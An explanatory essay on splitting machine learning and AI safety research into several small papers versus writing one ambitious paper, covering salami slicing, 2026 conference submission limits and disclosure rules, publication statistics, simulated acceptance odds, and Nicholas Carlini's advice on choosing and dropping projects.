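# Many small papers or one ambitious paper in machine learning and AI safety research

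## What splitting research means and what a paper is worth to its author

Researchers largely decide for themselves how much to put in each paper. In machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, and in AI safety, which studies how to keep such programs from doing harm, most papers are short, and a project often produces more results than fit comfortably in one. Suppose three people spend a year working on how to detect false answers from a language model. They produce a new detection method, an analysis of why it works, and a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions that other groups can use to compare their detectors. They could publish all of this in one paper or split it into three.

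Splitting, used here as a neutral term, means publishing the results of one project as several papers. Salami slicing is splitting to raise the paper count when one paper would have served readers better. The least publishable unit is the smallest amount of work that a venue (a journal or a conference) will accept as a paper. If the three colleagues divided their benchmark into four subject areas and submitted each as a separate paper, with much the same introduction and conclusions, they would be salami slicing, and each paper would be close to the least publishable unit.

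Richardson, in *Recent encounters with atom-thin salami slicing*, traces the term "least publishable unit" to a 1981 piece in *Science* and the salami image to a 1982 editorial in *Geoscience Canada*, which apparently borrowed it from politics. The Hungarian Stalinist leader Mátyás Rákosi had used the term "salami tactics" for cutting away a rival party bit by bit. The *Science* piece, Broad's *The publishing game*, was a news article, though it is often called an editorial. In it, Broad complained about counting publications. Van Der Weyden, in *Publish and perish*, recalls Broad's example of James Watson, whom Harvard promoted to associate professor on 18 publications, including the famous one on DNA, and adds that most later candidates would need 50 or even 100.

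In *Salami slicing*, a guide for early-career social scientists, Adams (2022) advises authors to ask why they need several papers. An author who can name a separate question and contribution for each paper may publish from the same data more than once. An author whose reasons are the publication count, a journal's word limit, or the convenience of rerunning one method with slight changes is slicing, and one who is still unsure should merge the papers. Each paper should also disclose the others, since a reader who takes them for independent studies will count the same evidence twice. By this standard, the four-way cut of the benchmark fails, but the three-paper version of the detection project passes fairly easily, because whether a detector works, why it works, and how anyone should measure detectors are different questions.

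Adams came to the subject after mistakenly withdrawing two papers in a panic about salami slicing. A journal had suggested splitting a twelve-thousand-word manuscript, so Adams had written one paper for psychologists and the other for sociologists. The editors thought the withdrawal was needless. At the other extreme, Richardson lists six articles that largely the same authors published in one journal within four months, under one ethics approval. Each correlated a different set of jaw measurements with the patient's sex.

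Most cases lie between these, and working scientists seem to judge them much as Adams does. The astronomers interviewed for *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021) approved of splitting results when it made them easier to communicate, and disapproved when it only raised the number of papers. Two of them admitted to doing it anyway, and one said that "there is no sainthood in being a scientist." The practice can hurt a researcher's reputation. In *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), another interview study, a faculty member said that colleagues notice such papers, and that someone who writes them two or three years in a row becomes known for it.

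### What small papers gain and what they cost

The strongest practical reason to split is speed. The three colleagues can release the detection method in spring while they are still collecting test questions for the benchmark. Speed matters more in AI than in most fields. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the conference system, estimates that the life cycle of AI research is often under seven months and says it is common for work to be out of date by the time its authors present it. Priority, the credit for being first, also depends on speed, because someone else may publish the method while a group holds it back until the benchmark is ready. Small papers are also easier to read and to check, because each makes one main claim.

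Splitting research also lets a team share credit more widely. By convention, the first author of a machine learning paper is the person who did most of the work, though authors sometimes share first place, with a footnote. Three papers can give each of three junior researchers a first authorship. Kann, Dudy and McCarthy (2022), in *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research*, show why this matters more as teams grow. The average paper at ACL, a leading conference in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), had 2.25 authors in 2000 and 4.65 in 2021, and readers often cannot tell what each author did. They propose publishing a statement of who contributed what. That would solve some of the problem without splitting the research, though a line in a contribution statement is worth less on a CV than a first authorship.

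The first argument against splitting is that it repeats work. Every paper needs its own introduction, survey of earlier work and account of the experimental set-up. Reviewers repeat work too. Kann and colleagues point out that one substantial paper takes less time to review than five separate ones, especially when the five go to different people. If a venue assigns three reviewers to each submission, splitting the detection project into three papers means nine reviews instead of three, and up to nine people must learn the same set-up.

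Splitting also spreads a study's findings across several papers. Adams, drawing on work by Urbanowicz and Reinke in ecology and evolutionary biology, describes readers who must find the pieces, work out what is new in each and reassemble the original study before they can judge it. Someone who reads only the paper on the detection method may never learn that the companion analysis found the cases in which the method fails. Authors get most of the benefits of splitting while reviewers and readers bear much of the burden, so we should expect more splitting than readers would choose.

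### How machine learning publishes

A machine learning paper usually appears first as a preprint, a version that the authors post online before it has passed peer review. Posting it dates their claim immediately, so slow reviewing has little effect on whether they get credit for being first. They can still lose that credit if they wait to post a result until the rest of their project is finished.

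Machine learning researchers formally publish mainly at conferences, while most other sciences use journals. Three leading conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and their deadlines are spread over the year. The ICML 2026 deadline was 28 January, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gave a deadline of 6 May. ICLR closed submissions for its 2027 meeting on 25 September 2026, one day after NeurIPS announced its decisions. A group that misses one deadline therefore has another within five months.

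These deadlines apply to main-track papers, which are fully reviewed and published in the proceedings. ICML allows eight pages of main text at submission, and NeurIPS allows nine. Workshop papers are shorter and usually get a lighter review, and they are written for a smaller meeting attached to the conference. One 2026 workshop, for example, set a limit of four pages in its *Instructions* and promised accepted authors a poster. Some journals, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, accept papers all year. NeurIPS (2026), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track*, gave 88 journal papers a place on its programme.

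This arrangement encourages more papers per project than journal publishing does, for largely mechanical reasons. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (Blockeel, Kersting and colleagues, 2012), which proposed a journal track for the main European machine learning conference, describes them. A journal has no submission deadline, and its reviewers can ask for more work and then look at the same paper again, so an incomplete paper can grow. Conference reviewers decide only once, so a reviewer who wants to know why the detection method works can only accept the paper without the analysis or reject it. Authors who foresee this submit the method now and the analysis at the next deadline. Page limits also lead authors to divide a contribution to make it fit, and deadlines lead them to submit unpolished papers that then need incremental follow-ups.

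Blockeel and colleagues also summarise a 2009 article by the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, who argued that the conference system leads researchers to publish more papers per project, though together those papers probably contain only as much as one journal article. They said that authors submit almost anything almost anywhere, because acceptance helps their careers and rejection does virtually no harm. These are the judgements of experienced editors and organisers, and neither pair of arguments includes a count of how many projects researchers split.

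The page limit is a weaker excuse for splitting a paper than it was, since ICML now allows appendices of any length. But an appendix is a bad place for an important result. *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021) describes an arms race in which authors put more and more material into appendices, though it is common knowledge that most reviewers don't read them. If the three colleagues put their analysis in an appendix, they publish it more or less unchecked. The benchmark could go to NeurIPS's separate track for evaluations and datasets, which has its own call for papers. So Adams's rule that a word limit never justifies a split is hard to apply strictly in machine learning, where a second paper may be the only way to get the second result reviewed.

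### How papers become career capital

Career capital is the skills, reputation, contacts and credentials that help a researcher get later positions. Working on a paper teaches skills and brings collaborators, and a result that others use builds a reputation. The paper is also a credential, which a stranger can count, unlike the other benefits. A hiring committee that cannot judge a proof or an experiment can still see that a selective conference accepted four of a candidate's papers, and four looks better than two. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020), a report on discussions at a NeurIPS 2019 workshop, states that most researchers, whether students, professors or employees of industry labs, get credit for the number of papers they place at prestigious venues, which is not the same as producing useful knowledge.

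The fullest complaint about the results came from Kann and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that some NLP researchers split the work of one substantial paper into two to five thinner papers of similar structure. They attributed this partly to how few resources NLP projects need, since they can often reuse existing data and code. They cited Marek Rei's tally of the 14 most productive first authors at the field's most prestigious conferences in 2021. One had nine first-author papers, two had six and eleven had five. Across all venues, the top three had 16, 7 and 7. At one week of full-time writing per paper, which Kann and colleagues considered a conservative estimate, the most productive author spent 16 weeks, nearly a third of the year, writing.

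They reported that junior researchers felt pushed into this. Quantity often outweighed quality in hiring, and PhD applicants struggled to find an advisor without several relevant publications already. The pressure also scared people away from ambitious projects that might end with nothing to publish. Their proposed remedies included capping the number of papers one person may submit, or penalizing people who submit too many weak ones. Some years later, in 2026, ICML acted against what Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, call "thinly sliced contributions".

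All this is weak evidence of splitting. The figure of two to five papers is an observation by people who know the field, not a survey result, and the tally covers 14 unusually productive people. The tally also doesn't show how many of the 16 papers began as one project.

Later figures for the whole of computer science suggest that splitting has not been the main cause of the growth in papers. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divided the credit for each preprint equally among its authors and compared 2010–2012 with 2023–2025. The average author appeared on 2.36 papers a year, up from 1.54. But the average team grew faster, from 2.64 people to 4.75, so each author's share of output fell from 0.58 of a paper to 0.50. Nearly all the growth in papers came from growth in the number of authors. If authors in general had started splitting the same work into more papers,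 that share should have risen, unless the work had also come to need many more people.

A small number of prolific authors could still be splitting their work heavily without it showing in the averages. Li and colleagues followed first authors who were in the top five per cent by output in 2018–2020 and published in both 2021 and 2025. Between those two years the group's mean output rose by about a third, but its median stayed at two papers a year. They warn hiring and funding bodies not to expect researchers in general to keep up with the rising mean, since even in this group the typical author was not publishing faster.

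Chen and colleagues report a more alarming figure of over 4.5 AI papers per person a year, double the rate of a decade earlier. But they divide papers by the number of faculty members, excluding students, so a professor who takes on twice as many students can double the figure without anyone writing faster. Rieck makes a similar point about individual CVs in *Quality First and Other Advice*. A student's paper count partly reflects the size of the lab, because a big lab offers more projects to join. Rieck's advice, like much of the advice to AI safety researchers, is to put quality over quantity when in doubt, though without waiting for perfection.

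A committee may consider citations as well as the number of papers. In biomedicine, *Multiple publication on a single research study* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2007) found that doctoral projects reported in more articles collected more citations in total, and that the gain per additional article was larger when the articles were long. The sample was 96 applicants for a research fellowship from the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a foundation that supports basic research. Each applicant listed every article from their doctoral project, and the number ranged from 1 to 16, with a mean of 4 and a median of 3. Bornmann and Daniel concluded that publishing several articles from one study is worthwhile, provided that the articles are sizable.

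There are good reasons not to apply this result to the three colleagues and their detector. The applicants chose how many articles to write, and a richer project would tend to produce more articles and more citations even if splitting had no effect. Total citations also overstate the benefit of splitting, because a later author who uses the whole project may cite every part of it, and the parts can cite each other. The benefit was greatest for long articles in a field that publishes in journals. Eight or nine pages leave little room for a sizable report, and the study did not cover machine learning, where a preprint can reach readers months before a conference accepts it.

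## The 2026 conference rules against thinly sliced papers

ICML and ICLR tightened their submission rules in 2026. ICML now requires authors to show reviewers their related submissions, and ICLR limits how many papers an author may submit.

### ICML's disclosure rule

ICML's programme chairs use "thinly sliced contributions" to mean a large number of submissions with small variations on one theme. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that many submissions burden reviewers without necessarily advancing the field, and that generative AI tools had made this worse. They changed what counts as prior work rather than setting a minimum size for a paper. Prior work is the earlier research that reviewers use to judge whether a paper is new.

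Each paper an author submits to ICML 2026 counts as prior work for that author's other submissions there. Suppose the three colleagues submit their detection method, analysis and benchmark together. Each paper would normally mention the other two as related work, so it must cite and discuss them in the main text, and the colleagues must attach anonymised copies. A reviewer then judges the analysis as though the method were already published. Under its call for papers, ICML may reject a paper if publishing its companion would make it too incremental. The analysis would probably still add enough, since the method paper doesn't explain why the method works. If the colleagues split the benchmark into four papers by subject area, those would probably be too incremental, because a reviewer who has seen one learns little from the others.

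The rule is stricter about authors' own work than about other people's. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* excuses authors from discussing papers that appeared less than two months before the deadline, unless those papers share an author with the submission. It treats leaving out a related submission as abuse of peer review even if the two papers differ in substance. A team with a good reason for writing two papers can therefore still break the rule by forgetting a citation.

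ICML may desk-reject the offending paper (reject it without full review) or desk-reject every paper by any of its authors. Agarwal and colleagues warn group leaders that the penalty applies whether or not they knew of the abuse. A professor with twelve submissions could have all twelve rejected over one student's paper, which would also penalize the students who wrote the other eleven. ICML also keeps a list of violators' names and may give it to other conferences that ask.

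ICML does not appear to have published a count of papers it rejected for thin slicing, but it is evidently willing to reject papers over their authors' conduct. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken its rules on using large language models (LLMs). A reciprocal reviewer is a qualified author who reviews in return for submitting.

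Those violations were easier to catch than slicing. ICML used watermark detection, which flagged about 1% of reviews as LLM-generated (Zhong, 2026, *Want Better ML Reviews?*) but probably missed most of the violations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) surveyed reviewers, and 22.5% of the respondents whom ICML had forbidden to use an LLM said they had used one. Slicing leaves no watermark to detect, and reviewers cannot see authors' names. At a conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, two companion papers may easily go to different people. The organisers could search for overlapping author lists, but someone would still have to decide which topics are related.

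The rule also applies only to papers submitted to the same ICML. The three colleagues could submit the method there in January and the analysis to NeurIPS in May, and no ICML reviewer would see the analysis. ICML forbids submitting substantially similar papers to two conferences at once, but a method and an analysis of it are not that similar. The rule's wording may also change. Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced new policies for the next conference in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, and its deadline is 22 January.

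### ICLR's limits on numbers

ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions to its 2027 conference. It also limits each author to one submission on which no author qualifies as a reciprocal reviewer. To qualify, a researcher needs an accepted paper at one of about 25 listed conferences and journals. If none of the three colleagues had one, they would have to submit only one of their three papers or merge them. ICLR warns authors who are over either limit when they submit their abstracts. If they are still over at the full-paper deadline, it desk-rejects their papers at random until they comply.

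ICLR's reviewing rules also mean more reviewing for researchers who split their work. Each submission with a qualified author needs one who will review at least three papers, and anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six. If all three colleagues qualify, they owe three reviews between them for one merged paper, but eighteen if they all sign three separate papers.

The organisers' main reason for the limits is a shortage of reviewers. A fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts, and ICLR's chairs say that AI systems now produce "paper-shaped objects" even for users who cannot check the claims in them. ICLR (2025) had already said in November 2025 that it would desk-reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it.

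About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from authors who had submitted several such papers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of them. The acceptance rate for those that went to full review was about half the rate for papers with an author on the programme committee. The chairs say they limited this group instead of excluding it because many of the papers were excellent.

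The chairs intended the 20-paper cap to stop mass submission of low-quality papers, and to stop qualified researchers from lending their names to get around the other limit. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the cap that high because junior members of large groups often cannot control which papers their professor signs. The year before, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers. Many of them had acceptance rates well below the average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted.

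Other venues have adopted similar limits. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, keeps a cap of 25 papers per author and has added the one-paper limit for teams without a qualified reviewer. Raffel writes in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has decided on annual quotas.

None of these numbers distinguishes a slice from a complete paper. An author could split one project into ten papers and stay well within ICLR's cap. ICLR relies on persuasion to discourage this. In its call for papers, it tells experienced authors that they can perhaps now finish a typical project in half the time, and asks them to use the time saved for "your slow science, and your most complete and most exciting work."

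The limits did not prevent a surge in submissions. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. There seems to be no official total for 2027 yet, but Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000 in a social media post and shared a table in which that figure exceeded all earlier years combined. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, also expected more than 60,000. They give NeurIPS's totals as 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. Nobody can say how many papers ICLR would have received without the limits. ICLR's final decisions are due on 16 December 2026, so in early December there were no acceptance figures to compare with the previous year's.

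### Whether researchers write more

A per-author cap makes most sense if individual authors are writing more. Li and colleagues traced nearly all the growth in computer science papers between 2010 and 2025 to growth in the number of authors. They measure how much each author writes by fractional output, which splits each paper equally among its authors and adds up an author's shares for the year. Someone who writes one paper alone and another with three colleagues has a fractional output of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Since the shares in each paper add up to one, the total number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by their average fractional output.

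Between 2021 and 2025 the number of authors posting computer science preprints on the server arXiv rose from about 156,000 to 309,000. Average fractional output stayed at about half a paper a year. But the people behind the average changed a great deal, as Li and colleagues' figures show:

| Authors | Number | Average fractional output, 2021 | Average fractional output, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
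| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Returned after an absence in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| Active in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |

So the researchers who stayed published 41.3% more, but the arrival of many newcomers with low output hid the increase. Part of it may reflect advancing careers, since a doctoral student in 2021 could be supervising students by 2025. AI tools and splitting work into smaller papers could also have contributed, and the study does not separate these causes.

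Output also became more unequal among authors who kept publishing. Li and colleagues sorted authors into twenty groups by their output in 2018–2020, and inequality rose within every group. Even in the group that had been most productive by fractional output, 56% increased their output and 43% reduced it.

A few authors now write many papers each, but most papers come from other people. Li and colleagues counted about 2,500 people with a fractional output above four in 2025. These people were less than 1% of authors and produced about 11% of the papers, so the total would fall by less than 6% even if they all halved their output.

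The study also found that roughly three-quarters of the authors who posted their first computer science preprint on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about limits on newcomers. ICLR's chairs concede that their one-paper limit may constrain established researchers from other fields.

### What the caps achieve

Zhong argues that submission caps mostly shorten author lists. When a professor reaches the limit, the team can take their name off its less important papers and submit them anyway. Zhong admits to having no direct evidence of this, but cites suggestive figures from ICLR 2025. The most prolific author appeared on 42 submissions and the 25th most prolific on 21, but no one was first author of more than seven, and the 100th most prolific first author had three. A cap of 20 would therefore hardly affect the people who write the thinly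 sliced papers.

Removing an author is sometimes right, because a professor who barely contributed should not have been listed. But the one-paper limit for unqualified teams also gives them a reason to add authors. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that qualified researchers may now offer "gift authorships", putting their names on work they had no part in so that a team can submit more.

A fixed cap can also hurt people who have submitted very little. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, points out that when a senior researcher reaches the cap, junior co-authors may be unable to submit their own work. Shah, who was ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair, proposes charging each author less for a paper with more authors. Dividing the charge equally would invite teams to add spurious names, because each extra name would cut the cost quickly. Shah therefore makes the cost fall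 more slowly, in line with a model of how much credit the lead author keeps as the author list grows. For a paper with *a* authors, each author pays

*f*(*a*) = *N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞) / *H*ₐ, where *H*ₐ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*.

Here *N*₁ is both the number of papers a solo author may submit and each author's budget, and *N*∞ is the most papers anyone may submit, however many co-authors they have. In Shah's example these are 2 and 20. A three-author paper counts as 0.1 + 0.9/1.83, or about 0.59, against each author's budget. The three colleagues could submit their three papers, which would use 1.77 of each author's budget of 2, but not the benchmark in four slices, which would use 2.36.

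No conference has tested its limits in a controlled experiment, so the best available comparison is a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues. In their model, each paper has a quality, and each reviewer sees that quality plus random error. They set the size of the error from a 2014 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and their average scores correlated at 0.55. The model predicted that a second committee would accept about half of the papers the first had accepted, as happened in 2014 and again when NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021. This match is good evidence that the model captures how much reviewers disagree, but it can't show whether they are right, because quality in the model means only what reviewers' judgments have in common.

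Arbuzov and colleagues did not simulate the 20-paper cap, because it affects almost nobody. In their simulation, they found that ICLR's rule for new authors would block 3.6% of submissions and save about 4% of reviewing hours. It would not improve selection, since the conference would accept 89% of the top 3% of papers, compared with 91% with no limit. Authors in their first cycle would lead 76% of the blocked papers, though they make up about 29% of authors and are as able as everyone else in the model.

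They also tried a much stricter limit, under which each lead author submits only the two papers they rate highest. This saves 24% of reviewing hours, and the papers that authors drop are worse on average than those they keep. But about 6% of the best papers (the top 3%) are never reviewed. Arbuzov and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, though the conference still accepts 89% of the best papers, the same share as under ICLR's far less effective rule.

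The result depends on authors judging their own papers more accurately than reviewers do. More importantly for splitting, simulated authors can only drop a third paper, whereas real authors could merge it into one of the other two. If many of the extra papers are slices, the simulation overstates how much good work a limit of two would lose.

Arbuzov and colleagues use these results to argue for a different reviewing process, in which other authors first rank short summaries and only the finalists get full reviews. If their untested assumptions about how well people judge summaries hold, this process would take a little over half as many expert hours as the current one.

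### How splitting changes the chance of acceptance

The same model gives a rough answer to whether splitting pays, at least in acceptances. Suppose a team can write one paper that would rank in the top 3–10% of submissions, or split the work into four weaker ones. A paper in the top 3–10% has a 74% chance of acceptance. The chance is 51% in the 10–25% band and 5% in the bottom half. The model's overall acceptance rate of 24.5% implies about 26% for the band between them. If reviewers decide on each paper independently, and the team submits only once, the results are:

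| What the team submits | Chance for each paper | Expected acceptances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One paper in the top 3–10% | 74% | 0.74 | 74% |
| Four papers in the 10–25% band | 51% | 2.04 | 94% |
| Four papers in the 25–50% band | about 26% | about 1 | about 70% |
| Four papers in the bottom half | 5% | 0.2 | 19% |

The last column for the 10–25% band is 100% minus the chance that all four papers are rejected, which is 0.49⁴ or about 6%. Splitting one good paper into four of that standard clearly improves the acceptance count, but splitting it into four from the bottom half is much worse than submitting it whole. Each part needs an 18.5% chance of acceptance for the four to match the single paper's expected 0.74 acceptances, and about 29% for the team to be as likely to get at least one paper accepted.

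Both assumptions matter. Four papers from one project share its weaknesses, so they tend to be rejected together. This lowers the chance of at least one acceptance but doesn't change the expected number of acceptances. Authors can also resubmit rejected papers, which makes submitting weak ones more worthwhile than a single round suggests. ICML has warned that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. Its disclosure rule discourages splitting, because a reviewer who has read one part may mark down the next as too incremental, and a team that hides the connection risks having all four rejected.

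Holding out for an outstanding paper doesn't reliably earn the conference's honours, a spotlight or an oral, either. In the simulation, a paper in the top 0.5% gets in 98% of the time, but the chairs give it one of these honours only 37% of the time. A team that holds out therefore has to get most of its reward from what readers later do with the paper, which varies far more between papers than acceptance does.

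## Nicholas Carlini's case for ambitious papers

*How to win a best paper award* (Carlini, 2026) argues that an ambitious paper is usually worth the wait. Nicholas Carlini finds ways to attack machine learning systems and works at the AI company Anthropic. *Nicholas Carlini*, a short biography from the AI safety training programme MATS, describes his job as studying "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models". The award in the essay's title came from the cryptography conference EuroCrypt in 2025. Carlini's home page lists six earlier best paper awards, three of them from ICML.

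The EuroCrypt paper is about model stealing, in which an attacker works out a neural network's internal parameters by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. The first such attacks needed the network's exact numerical scores. Carlini and four co-authors, including the cryptographer Adi Shamir, showed that an attacker who sees only the final label, such as "dog" or "car", can still recover the network in polynomial time, so the computation needed grows manageably with the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) later found an exception. Some neurons are almost always active, and recovering them can get exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

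In the essay, Carlini objects to looking for the smallest contribution that still counts as a paper. He thinks a researcher who does this will at best write mediocre papers. He writes that "one excellent paper is worth a thousand mediocre ones" and takes less time.

Carlini admits that dull papers are more likely to be accepted. Reviewers rejected most of his prize-winning papers at least once. Security conferences rejected one several times because it attacked semi-supervised learning, which trains models on mostly unlabelled data, and reviewers didn't believe that method worked. USENIX Security eventually accepted the paper and gave it an award. Arbuzov and colleagues' simulated acceptance rates for top papers leave out such delays.

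### What Carlini does in practice

In a typical year, Carlini thinks only one or two of his papers could be great. He writes the rest for practice, and because working on good-enough papers is how he finds the important ideas. ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas*, which lists his papers at machine learning venues, has nine for 2025, one of them with him as first author. The list doesn't include the EuroCrypt paper.

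He also starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. To avoid wasting months on the others, he begins with the sub-problem most likely to fail, since the parts he already knows how to solve won't show whether the idea is good. The three colleagues, for example, could try a crude detector on a few subtle falsehoods before they polish it or write test questions. If a project works but turns out dull, Carlini suggests turning it into a workshop paper or blog post and moving on.

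The 2025 EuroCrypt paper built on earlier papers in a series. Carlini published a model-stealing paper in 2020, and Shamir extended it in 2023. After hearing Shamir give a talk on the extension, Carlini spent twelve hours on a partial solution to a further problem and emailed it to him. That solution became the EuroCrypt paper. If Carlini had held back the 2020 result until he could steal a network from labels alone, Shamir would have had nothing to extend.

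### One idea, with nothing obvious missing

Carlini's rule that a paper should have exactly one idea is relevant to splitting work into several papers. He allows many experiments and some extensions, but they must all support that idea, because a reader who meets several ideas will remember none of them. He treats trouble finding a title as a sign that the paper covers too much.

The other rule is that a paper should be the "maximal" version of itself, with no obvious improvements left to make. If a method plainly applies to a second domain, the authors should try it there, and if they expect a criticism, they should answer it. They can leave smaller extensions to other researchers as a way into the topic.

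An author who follows both rules can give each idea in a project its own paper, but has to keep the evidence for each idea together. The three colleagues' benchmark would get its own paper. Splitting that paper into four by subject area would break the second rule, because anyone who read one would want the other three.

The analysis of why the detector works is harder to place. Readers of the method paper will want to know why it works, so if a few experiments are enough to explain it, they belong in that paper. If the analysis revealed something general about how language models represent falsehoods, it would be a second idea and could stand alone. A separate paper would pass Adams's test for social scientists more easily than Carlini's, since Adams mainly requires each paper to have its own question, while Carlini also wants the first paper to be complete without the second.

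None of this means that researchers should delay publishing their results. Carlini measures a contribution roughly by how many months would have passed before someone else made it. He adds that in a young field, publishing six months earlier can be exceptionally valuable, because people soon settle on a way of doing things.

### When to drop a nearly finished paper

Carlini advises researchers to drop even a paper that is 90% finished if they find something far more important to work on. He argues that some papers are 100 times as important as others, so the last tenth of the effort can achieve more on another project.

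Suppose a researcher has spent nine weeks on an ordinary paper worth 1 and needs one more week to finish it. The nine weeks don't matter, because the researcher can't get them back, so finishing the paper returns 1 a week. An important paper is worth 100 but takes ten weeks. If its chance of success is *p*, it returns 100*p*/10 = 10*p* a week on average, which is more than 1 when *p* is above 10%. For an important paper worth *V*, the break-even chance is 10/*V*.

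This assumes that a failed project takes all ten weeks. If the researcher tests the riskiest part first and learns of a failure after two weeks, the average time falls to 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) weeks, and the break-even chance falls to 2/(*V* − 8).

| Value of the important paper | Break-even chance, failure after ten weeks | Break-even chance, failure after two weeks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% | 2.2% |
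| 50 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Carlini finishes about one in five of the papers he starts. At a 20% chance of success, switching to a paper worth 100 is clearly right, but switching to one worth 20 makes sense only with early testing.

The calculation also assumes that there is always more important work to fill the time. If there is only one important paper to write, the researcher could finish the ordinary one first and start the important one a week late. A 20% chance of 100 is worth 20 on average, so the delay would have to reduce that value by more than 5% to justify dropping the ordinary paper. It might if a rival were close to publishing.

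A few papers are worth 100 ordinary ones, at least by citations. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted the citations that 1,527 papers submitted to ICML 2023 received over 16 months. The median paper received 4 and the most cited received 979, about 245 times as many. Only 22 of the papers received more than 150.

They are also hard to recognise in advance. Carlini concedes this, and warns that a new idea always sounds more exciting than one a researcher has worked on for months. He has also underrated ideas of his own, as shown by the old notes he published with comments in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024). One idea was to train a network with a hidden "backdoor" that makes it misclassify chosen inputs. He considered working on it in the summer of 2017 but decided it wouldn't be interesting, and another group published the idea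 later that year in the BadNets paper. He also built a defence that beat the best of its time, but never published it because he didn't think it was good enough, a judgement he now thinks was probably wrong.

Authors in general have some foresight about which of their papers will be cited most. Su and colleagues asked researchers with several ICML submissions to rank them. The papers they ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with over 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author. Chance alone would explain a good part of that, since up to half of the papers in the sample could have been somebody's first choice. The rankings still predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. But these authors were judging papers they had already written, and Carlini's advice requires much more foresight than telling apart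 papers whose citations differ by a factor of two on average.

### Whether more papers give more chances

In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Wei claims that an AI researcher can be world-class by being exceptional at one thing, such as creating a widely used benchmark, even while being incompetent at much else. If a researcher's best paper matters that much, attempting an ambitious one seems sensible. But writing many papers also gives more chances of a great one, and a weak paper does no harm beyond the time it takes.

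The best evidence for this comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, a 2016 study of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. They model a paper's citations after ten years as

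*c* = *Qp*,

where *Q* is the scientist's ability to turn a project into a well-cited paper and *p* is the potential of the project. *Q* stays roughly constant through a career, while *p* is a matter of luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist who writes more papers gets more draws.

Writing more papers improves a scientist's best paper surprisingly little. In the model, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for the best one to reach 30 citations on average, while the best of 100 papers by a scientist with a *Q* of 10 can be expected to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers adds 7 citations to the first scientist's best paper and a little over 50 to the second's, or roughly a fifth in each case. Doubling *Q* would double the citations of both papers. So if writing twice as many papers makes each of them more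 than about a sixth weaker, the scientist's best paper gets worse.

Splitting may not even provide the extra draws, because *p* is drawn once per project. The three colleagues made their draw when they chose to work on detecting false answers. If the subject turns out not to matter, all three papers will suffer, and the colleagues can only draw again by starting another project. The random-impact rule therefore supports Carlini's habit of starting many projects more than publishing one project in many pieces.

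Carlini similarly calls an award one sample from a distribution, and says that researchers control the distribution through the problems they choose and the effort they put in. In the model, that would mean raising *Q*. But Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 physicists' careers, and for 95% of them *Q* changed no more than chance would predict. This is some evidence against Carlini's view that taste comes from practice, but it doesn't refute it. Physicists whose careers last 20 years may have acquired their taste early, and the study didn't test what happens when someone deliberately writes fewer papers.

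Later research found that a scientist's most cited papers tend to cluster. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and confirmed that the best paper can come at any point in a career. But a scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as chance would predict, and *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) replicated this clustering. About 90% of the scientists in the 2017 study had at least one hot streak, a period in which their papers did unusually well. These streaks typically lasted 3.7 years, and scientists published no more than usual during them.

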